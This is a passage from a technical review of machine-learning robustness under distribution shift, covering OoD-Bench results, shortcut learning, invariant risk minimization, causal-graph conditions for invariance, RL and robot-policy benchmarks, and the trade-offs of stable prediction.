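where S is the set of features found in only one dataset, T is the set found in both, and both amounts lie between 0 and 1. To estimate them, the team trains a network to tell which dataset a picture comes from, then compares how the features it learns are distributed in each.

OoD-Bench compared ordinary training (ERM) with 15 algorithms designed for distribution shift, using four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. An algorithm gained a point on a dataset if its accuracy was above the error bar for ERM and lost one if it was below, and points were added up separately for each type of shift. The three algorithms that came out ahead of ERM on diversity shift all came out behind on correlation shift, and the two that came out ahead on correlation shift were both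 behind on diversity shift. Across the 15 algorithms, the correlation between the two totals, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.1.

If these algorithms had strengthened a general trait to different degrees, the correlation should have been positive. But with 15 algorithms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.4, and many of the points reflect tiny differences. On one dataset, the error bar for ERM rounds to zero, so an algorithm earned a point for reaching 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%.

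Success on one correlation shift did not reliably carry over to another either. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that predict the label in the same way across training datasets. On Colored MNIST, where a digit's color predicts its label in training but not in testing, it reached 60.2% against 29.9% for ERM. On a dataset of faces, it was slightly worse than ERM, at 85.4% against 87.2%.

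Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and found that pretraining and data augmentation brought large gains in many settings, but the best method varied across datasets and shifts. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2022) attribute this inconsistency to differences in the causal structure of the data.

Suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car during training. Methods designed to remove one of these shortcuts often increased the network's reliance on the other. The paper also reports that nearly every modern vision model tested used a shortcut in ImageNet, a watermark on many pictures of one category.

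If a team makes the background uninformative when training the animal classifier, the classifier may learn to look for fences or milking equipment instead. Robustness to new backgrounds would then go up while robustness to missing fences went down, so the two could hardly be measures of one trait. The researchers also found a way around this trade-off. Their method trains several last layers on the same features, each for a different type of change, and learns which to rely on for a given picture. That fits Kirichenko and colleagues' evidence that a network can hold the features for many shifts but need to weight them differently for each.

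### What broad training achieves

A defender of the general trait can reply that these experiments trained against one narrow change, which teaches a model to handle that change without making it more robust in general. Broader training does often help on many shifts at once. AutoAugment, for example, improved accuracy on 14 of Yin and colleagues' 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, even without its brightness and contrast transformations, which the team had removed because the test includes them. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy on 11 of 12 corruptions. Accuracy on clean images rose by only about a point on each dataset, so better general accuracy is unlikely to explain the average gains of 8 to 9 points on corrupted images.

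The same team ran the experiment that should suit the general trait best. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on all the others at the same strength and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13, compared with ordinary training. The size of the gain depended on what remained in training:

| Corruption left out | Ordinary training | Training on the others |
|---|---|---|
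| Impulse noise | 54% | 90% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 93% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 94% |
| Contrast | 82% | 90% |
| Fog | 90% | 91% |
| Brightness | 95% | 94% |

The gains were large when the missing corruption was a noise or a blur, in which case other noises or blurs stayed in the training set. Accuracy on fog and brightness barely improved. Ordinary training already did well on both, but AutoAugment reached 95% on fog and 96% on brightness, so there was still room to improve. Training on many corruptions seems to have helped mainly with corruptions similar to those in the training set, as one would expect from the six groups.

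Researchers can also produce broad gains by covering the frequencies one by one in training. According to *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), AugMix makes a network more robust at some high and middle frequencies, and adding wave patterns to the mixture of training transformations makes it much less sensitive across all of them. That network's broad robustness therefore looks like a collection of narrower tolerances with a common cause, the training recipe.

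Increasing a network's size does not target any particular shift, so gains from it on several shifts are harder to explain as separate invariances. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger models were more robust on several of their real-world shifts. But Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees*, added noise to handwritten digits and found that using networks with 5 to 25 million parameters instead of 0.37 million narrowed the gaps between the models that were best at different noise strengths, but did not close them.

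They also trained a new last layer on CLIP's image features to read the digits. On clean digits it matched a network trained from scratch, but at the mildest level of noise it fell more than 40 points behind with one of the two designs. On rotated digits, CLIP was slightly worse than the network trained from scratch at small angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that rotated objects are common in CLIP's training data and Gaussian noise is rare. If so, even a very large and varied dataset makes a model robust to particular shifts, not to shifts in general.

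### Agents and robots

Most of these experiments concern classifiers, which label one picture at a time. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so a shift can enter at several points. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of this process as

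p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′),

where s is the state of the world, o what the agent observes, a its action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor can change on its own. A robot may start from a new position, its camera may tilt, rounding may alter its choice of action, obstacles may begin to move, or the rewards may change.

The team trained three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a goal on a 30 by 30 grid. After 250 episodes they changed one factor and continued training for another 150. DQN recovered best when the obstacles began to move, returning close to its earlier success rate, but this shift was the most harmful of the five for PPO. Moving the agent's view by one square sharply reduced the performance of DQN and A2C but barely affected PPO. These results concern relearning after a change in a very simple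 world, with five runs per condition.

The researchers found similar reversals in published scores for agents that had no chance to relearn. On a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, two methods called PIE-G and SGQN had nearly the same success rate before any shift (86% and 89%). After strong color changes, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After strong changes to the camera view, SGQN did better, succeeding 51% of the time to PIE-G's 16%. General skill at the task can't explain the reversal, because the two methods started so close together.

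*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested a larger set of 17 policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The policies performed simulated tabletop tasks under 42 types of change, 22 made before the task and 20 triggered while the robot was working. Their ranking depended on the type of change. LingBot-VA and FastWAM did best when the robot's starting state or calibration differed, succeeding 98% and 88% of the time. When the camera or the images changed before the task, they ranked fifteenth and last, succeeding 36% and 5% of the time.

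In the published scores for the 17 policies, success after changes to the scene correlates at 0.67 with success after changes to the robot. This correlation comes largely from two weak policies that did badly on everything, so it is weaker evidence for a general trait than it appears. Holding success on the unaltered tasks fixed, to control for general skill, lowers the correlation to about −0.15, though the confidence interval is wide, from about −0.6 to 0.4.

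Policies that were robust to each of two changes alone were not always robust to both together. With one pair of changes, five policies each succeeded 70% to 99% of the time under either change alone but 9% to 13% of the time under both. This result is hard to interpret because the benchmark has eight test tasks and every policy scored close to one in eight under both changes. The combination may have made seven of the tasks nearly impossible for any current policy.

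One comparison in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* comes close to training for some shifts and testing on others. It covers two versions of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, one fine-tuned on the original tasks and the other on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark of altered tasks. Their average success rates were almost identical, at 59.3% and 59.2% under changes set in advance and 64.3% and 63.8% under changes during execution. The LIBERO-Plus training evidently did not produce a general tolerance of change. It also brought no clear gain in any single category, so it may have been too weak to teach the policy much.

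## What causal theory says about invariance

Training methods that help under one distribution shift often do nothing or do harm under another. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, attribute this to how the data were generated. In image data, for example, background and label may be correlated because one influences the other, because something else influences both, or because of how the images were selected. They use causal graphs to prove that each case requires a different kind of invariance.

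### Reading independence off a graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In the animal classifier's data, the animal's shape influences the label that an annotator chooses, and shape and background both influence the pixels. An intervention changes the mechanism that determines one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Moving the cows to a beach changes the background of the photographs but not how annotators choose a label based on shape.

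Two variables are independent (A ⊥ B) if knowing one gives no information about the other, and conditionally independent given a third (A ⊥ B | C) if this is true among cases with the same value of C. A causal graph determines which of these statements must hold. Suppose rain makes grass grow and good grass makes cows fat. Rain and fat cows are then correlated overall, but independent among fields with equally good grass. The same is true of two variables with a common cause. If rich farms have both better fences and rarer breeds because they are rich, fences and breed are correlated overall but independent among equally rich farms.

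The rule reverses when two arrows meet at one variable. Selecting on this common effect creates a dependence between its causes. If you toss two independent coins many times and keep only the tosses with at least one head, then among those tosses a tail on one coin guarantees a head on the other.

### From stable causes to invariant risk minimization

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causal models. The distribution of a variable Y given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself. In symbols, Y = g(X_S, ε), where X_S are the direct causes and both g and the distribution of the noise ε stay fixed.

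One method works backward from invariance to find the causes of a variable Y. It takes data from several settings, called environments, and tests every subset of the candidate variables to see whether Y relates to it identically in all environments. It counts a variable as a cause only if every subset that passes includes it. The method is cautious, and it depends on the environments being different. If they are identical, subsets that include no causes may pass.

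This works for a short list of measured variables, but no single pixel is the cause of a label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore look for invariance in features that a network computes. They illustrate the aim with three variables. X₁ is noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus more noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ an effect. These are the best linear predictions of Y in two environments:

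| Inputs | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, is the same in both cases. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, the regression on both variables, fitted at σ² = 10, predicts a Y of about 909,000, while the regression on X₁ alone works as well as before.

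Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features Φ on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every training environment e:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimizing R_e(w ∘ Φ) for every e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The constraint is hard to compute, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and add a penalty, λ·‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖². The penalty is large when scaling the network's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that examples with the same features have the same average label in every environment. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor has this property in all the environments that interventions could produce, leaving the label's own mechanism alone, exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes. The same predictor has the lowest worst-case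 error.

Invariant Risk Minimization tested its method, IRM, on Colored MNIST. The label records whether a digit is below 5, but the researchers flipped it at random for a quarter of the images, so a classifier that ignores color can be right at most 75% of the time. Color agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. On the test images, ordinary training (ERM) reached 17.1% accuracy and IRM reached 66.9%.

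### Four relations between attribute and label

Kaur and colleagues assume a graph in which the causal features X_c determine the label Y, apart from noise, and the pixels depend on both X_c and a spurious attribute A. They then distinguish four ways in which A can relate to Y. The animal classifier's backgrounds could illustrate all of them:

| Relation | How it could arise for backgrounds | X_c ⊥ A | X_c ⊥ A given Y |
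|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Backgrounds vary in the same way for every animal | Holds | Holds |
| Causal | Someone chooses a background to suit each label | Fails | Holds |
| Confounded | One archive has mostly pasture pictures, and its staff label doubtful animals as cows | Holds | Fails |
| Selected | A website keeps mostly pictures whose background suits the label | Fails | Holds |

The two conditions are plain independence, which requires the features to be unrelated to the attribute overall, and independence within each label. Many training methods force the features a network learns to satisfy one of these conditions.

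Plain independence is the wrong requirement in the causal case because shape influences the label and the label influences the background. Suppose half the pictures show cows, shape determines the label, and 90% of cows but only 10% of other animals appear on grass. A classifier that uses only shape is always right, and it labels 90% of the pictures with grass and 10% of those without as cows. Plain independence requires these two rates to be equal, so enforcing it would penalize the use of shape, which the classifier should rely on. No classifier with equal rates can be right on more than 60% of these pictures.

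Independence within each label fails in the confounded case because shape and archive both influence the label. Suppose half the animals have a cow's outline and, independently, half the pictures come from the archive. All of the archive's pictures show pasture, and no others do. A picture is labeled "cow" if it shows a cow's outline or comes from the archive. Among pictures labeled "cow," all of those without pasture show a cow's outline, but only half of those with pasture do. As with the coins, two independent causes can become correlated when we look only at cases where their common effect has the same value.

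The causal features thus satisfy different independence conditions in different cases. Kaur and colleagues prove that if a classifier's features violate a condition that the causal features satisfy, the classifier's output must depend on the attribute. They then construct two datasets that differ in how often the attribute accompanies each label, and the classifier's loss is higher on one than on the other. They conclude that a method that always imposes the same independence condition must fail on some kind of shift, even when only one attribute shifts.

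When the causal features themselves vary between environments, for example because each contains different breeds, the conditions hold only among pictures from the same environment.

### The colored and rotated digits

Kaur and colleagues' own method, CACM, takes the relation between each attribute and the label as an input and imposes the matching condition. They compared it with ERM and 14 established methods on digits whose color, rotation or both changed. Color was a causal attribute, agreeing with the label for 90% and 80% of training images and 10% of test images. Rotation was independent of the label, at 15° and 60° in training and 90° in testing. In OoD-Bench's terms, the color change is a correlation shift and the rotation a diversity shift. The label noise again limited a color-blind classifier to 75%. These are the accuracies on the test images:

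| Method | Condition it imposes | Color | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | Same label for the same features in every environment | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| MMD | Plain independence from the environment | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Conditional MMD | Independence from the environment within each label | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | Chosen to suit each attribute | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

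The color results are less decisive than they look because CACM received each training image's color as a separate input, an advantage unrelated to the choice of condition. The other methods received only the images and their environments. IRM's 50.0% is what guessing would score with two equally common labels. On rotation, all 16 methods scored between 60.6% and 62.5%, so the comparison shows only that none of them helped. When both attributes changed, CACM was the only method above 50%, and only by 4 points. Every method's settings were chosen using validation images from the same distribution as the test images, which a team facing an unknown shift would not have.

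A better test of the theory keeps the method and its information fixed and changes only the condition. Kaur and colleagues did this with photographs of toys, in which lighting depended on the type of toy during training but not in testing. Accuracy was 72.7% with unconditional independence from lighting, 76.2% with independence within each environment, 79.7% within each label, and 85.4% within each label and environment, which is the correct condition here. This order agrees with the theory. But ERM scored 65.5%, so even a wrong condition helped when the researchers tuned its strength. At higher strengths, accuracy with the wrong condition fell below 40%.

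The relation between attribute and label does not by itself predict which methods will work. Kaur and colleagues also tested the methods on Waterbirds, where the background is a causal attribute, like the digits' color. CACM scored highest on both datasets. Among the other methods, IRM scored highest on the colored digits and lowest on Waterbirds, while DANN did the reverse. Across ERM and the 14 established methods, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.5 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.8 to 0). Part of the reversal may come from the design, because the environments in Waterbirds were the backgrounds themselves.

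### Which way the arrow points

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had reached a similar result for text and a single attribute. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if changing Z would not change its output for any example. Nobody can observe the same review written with another sentiment, so they derived conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in observed data.

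In their analysis, the right independence condition also depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Readers judge a product review helpful because of what it says, so the text causes the label. If a third factor, such as the type of product, links sentiment and helpfulness, predictions of helpfulness must be independent of sentiment. A film reviewer writes the text to explain a star rating, so the label causes the text. Predictions of the rating must then be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating, whatever links rating and genre.

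They fine-tuned BERT on Amazon clothing reviews in which they had made the words "the" and "a" carry information about the rating. When they switched those words, the best model with the matching penalty changed its answer for 1.4% of reviews, and the best model with the mismatched penalty for 2.8%, with some loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, the models predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing," which was linked to sentiment in the training data. The mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than no penalty did. This is a stronger case than Kaur and colleagues' toy examples, because here the wrong condition did harm.

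A team must therefore know the causal graph to choose the condition, but the data often can't determine the graph. Kaur and colleagues point out that causal, confounded and selected relations are generally indistinguishable in the data if the causal features also vary between environments. Even for image labels, the direction of causation is open to argument. In the imagined dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one student reports the view that the label comes first because a handwritten digit is an effect of the writer's intention. The other replies that annotators look at the pixels and then choose the label.

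### Why IRM can still fail

Kaur and colleagues list IRM among the methods with a fixed condition. IRM requires the label to depend on the features in the same way in every environment, whereas the conditions in the table of relations require the features to be unrelated to the attribute. Kaur and colleagues assume that the label depends on the causal features in the same way under every shift they consider, so the causal features always satisfy IRM's condition. The problem is that other features may satisfy it too.

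Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments IRM needs to exclude features whose relation to the label differs between environments. In their model, a label of +1 or −1 produces invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d of these environmental features. Each environmental feature is Gaussian with mean +μ or −μ, depending on the label, and the environment sets μ. If the learner observes a linear transformation of the features, IRM recovers the ideal predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, there is normally a predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint, uses environmental features, and has a lower training loss than the ideal one, so it does better on IRM's objective.

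For example, suppose there are two environmental features, grass and fences, each with noise of variance 1. In one region, the means for cows are 1 for grass and 0.5 for fences, and in the other they are 0.5 and 1. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean 1.5 in both regions. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum meets IRM's criterion for invariance. A classifier that relied on the sum alone would be right about 86% of the time in either region, but only about 14% of the time in a region where both relations were reversed. Adding a third region with means of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, since its mean there is 2.

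In this model, each new environment excludes roughly one more combination of the environmental features, so invariance to all of them can't be obtained at once. Separate invariances would behave this way. The number of environments required is discouraging for photographs, in which very many things can vary.

The colored digits should be an easy case, since they have two training environments and only one environmental feature. IRM probably scored 50.0% in Kaur and colleagues' comparison because its penalty makes training difficult, not because there were too few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the penalty makes the result sensitive to the network's starting weights.

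For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that more environments may not be enough. They constructed a predictor that agrees with the ideal one on almost all the training data and with ERM elsewhere. The fraction of training data on which it differs from the ideal shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 1,000 such features and a typical choice of constants, that fraction is below one in a trillion, so the difference would not show up in any realistic dataset. In a new environment sufficiently far from the training ones, the predictor behaves like ERM almost everywhere, and it is wrong more than 95% of the time if the environmental features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this predictor, but it does mean that a predictor can satisfy the condition on the training environments without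 being invariant elsewhere.

### Many tests, one ideal

Kaur and colleagues' theorem restricts training methods, but it does not prove that robustness to color and robustness to rotation are unrelated abilities. A classifier whose output depended only on X_c would have the same accuracy under every shift that fits the graph, whichever of the four relations produced it. In principle, then, a single property, reliance on the causal features, could explain good scores on all the tests, as the general-trait view requires.

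Real classifiers can fall short of that ideal in many ways. One may ignore color but not lighting, and another the reverse. Whether their scores on different tests rise together depends on whether training moves them toward the ideal on all attributes at once, which the causal graph does not imply.

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) describes a case in which a classifier had to learn two invariances from different data. The method uses pairs of pictures that share the object and differ in something irrelevant, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. It computes features for both pictures with a fixed pretrained network, finds the directions in which the features differ most across all the pairs, and deletes those directions before fitting a classifier. On UrbanCars, where background and a nearby object are both spurious, combining pairs that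 varied the background with pairs that varied the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either kind alone.

Their theory also shows what happens when the pairs neglect one kind of variation. The error from estimating the directions grows with

√(s/g) · √(d/k),

where s is the variance of the noise in the pairs, d the number of features, k the number of pairs, and g the average squared variation in the least-covered direction. (A smaller term in s/g comes on top.) Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs and each changes the features by one unit, along one direction for background and a perpendicular one for objects. With 500 pairs of each kind, g is 0.5. With 990 background pairs and 10 object pairs, g is 0.01, and this part of the error bound is about seven times as large, although the number of pairs is the same.

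A network that relies only on causal features may still fail to find them in an unfamiliar picture. All the methods that Kaur and colleagues compared stayed below 63% accuracy on digits rotated by 90°, although a classifier using the digit's shape could have reached 75%. The rotated digits have the same causal features as the others, but a network trained only on rotations of 15° and 60° may not be able to extract them.

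### Where the ideal breaks down

The ideal assumes that P(Y|X_c) stays fixed, but it sometimes changes. If an agricultural agency decides to count water buffalo as cattle, the same shape gets a different label, and relying on shape makes a classifier wrong. Peters and colleagues exclude interventions on the label for this reason, and Arjovsky and colleagues allow only the label's noise to vary.

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) call an arrow in the causal graph unstable if its strength or form may differ between environments. A prediction of Y from some inputs is stable if the mechanism that produces Y is stable and no open path between those inputs and Y contains an unstable arrow.

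One model was trained to predict death from pneumonia. Patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital often sent them straight to intensive care. The model learned that asthma meant low risk, which would be a dangerous rule for deciding whom to admit. In the causal graph, the arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable, since another hospital may have a different policy. If the data had recorded who went to intensive care, a model could have used that information to make stable predictions.

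When the unstable arrow involves something unrecorded, ordinary prediction may have no good solution. Suppose a hospital's departments differ in how often their patients have pneumonia and in the style of their chest X-rays, and nobody recorded the department. Style and image are then both connected with pneumonia through an unstable arrow. Subbaswamy and colleagues sort the possible remedies into three levels:

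- Conditional distributions use some of the recorded variables and drop the rest. In this example, the only stable one is the overall frequency of pneumonia, which makes no use of the X-ray.
- Interventional distributions predict what would happen if someone set the style by hand. This removes every arrow into style, including the unstable one, and keeps the information in the image.
- Counterfactual distributions remove a single arrow. In a linear model, this amounts to subtracting one variable's effect from another, as in Z* = Z − λX.

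Each level can express everything the one before it can and preserves more of the useful information. But the data may not be enough to estimate an interventional or counterfactual distribution, and counterfactuals require further assumptions about the form of the equations.

The best stable predictor therefore depends on which arrows in the causal graph are unstable. If only the link between label and background can change, a model may safely use every other correlation, causal or not. A predictor that uses only direct causes is safe against a much wider set of changes, but it gives up accuracy for protection it may not need. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail, even if detail is useful in every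 environment, so it may not have the lowest worst-case error.

The three-variable example shows how much accuracy can be lost by using only causes as predictors. When σ² is 10, predicting Y from its cause alone gives a mean squared error of 10, while predicting it from both cause and effect gives 0.91. The causal predictor would do better only if the variance of the noise in X₂ rose to more than about twelve times its training value.

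Subbaswamy and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-rental scheme. They treated each season as an environment, trained on one, and tested on the other three. They searched for inputs with a stable relation to rentals and found only humidity and wind speed. Models that used only these two inputs had an average error of 58 in the new seasons, compared with 51 for models that used all the weather data. But their errors varied far less, with a range of 35 compared with 105. The stable models were therefore better only for someone worried about the worst season.

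Bai and colleagues bound a classifier's loss on new data by the sum of three terms: its loss on the training data, the effect of changes in how often the stable features take each value, and the effect of changes in the unstable features. Perfect invariance removes only the third term. If a herd in a new country consists mainly of a breed that was rare in training, and the classifier was weak on that breed, its accuracy falls even if it ignores every irrelevant feature.

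### Do robust models rely on causes?

*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares models on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, on subjects such as health, employment and education. In each task, some models used only the features that plausibly influence the outcome, and others used every feature. The models with every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on data like the training data and on data from a new domain. The causal models' accuracy also fell at least as much in the new domain.

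This is strong evidence about the shifts that people meet in such data, and it agrees with the average result for the bicycles. It does not contradict the theory, which guarantees the lowest worst-case error over all the interventions that the graph permits, including extreme ones. Moving a model to a new domain seldom reverses a correlation completely. Tables also usually lack some of the direct causes of an outcome like employment, and without all of them the relation is not guaranteed to stay fixed. But the result does undermine the idea that good scores on natural shifts are a sign of reliance on causal features, because the models that relied on such features alone scored worse in these tasks.

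In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If the decisions are optimal, the model is exact. The proof shows that someone who varied the shift gradually and noted when the agent changed its decision could work out the probabilities in the causal graph.

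The theorem covers a very large set of shifts, including interventions on all the variables that matter to the decision and mixtures of these interventions. The agent also learns which shift has occurred and may change its policy in response, whereas image classifiers in robustness tests have to use one fixed rule without knowing what has changed. The theorem is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's result because a model with no knowledge of causes can do well on a few natural shifts, though not on every possible one.

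If an agent met the theorem's conditions, its robustness to all those shifts would come from one source, its causal model. But a causal model consists of many separate mechanisms, and an agent could learn some of them correctly and others badly. For example, a farm robot might know how rain affects grass but be wrong about how grass affects cows. It would then adapt well to a wet year but badly to a new kind of feed.
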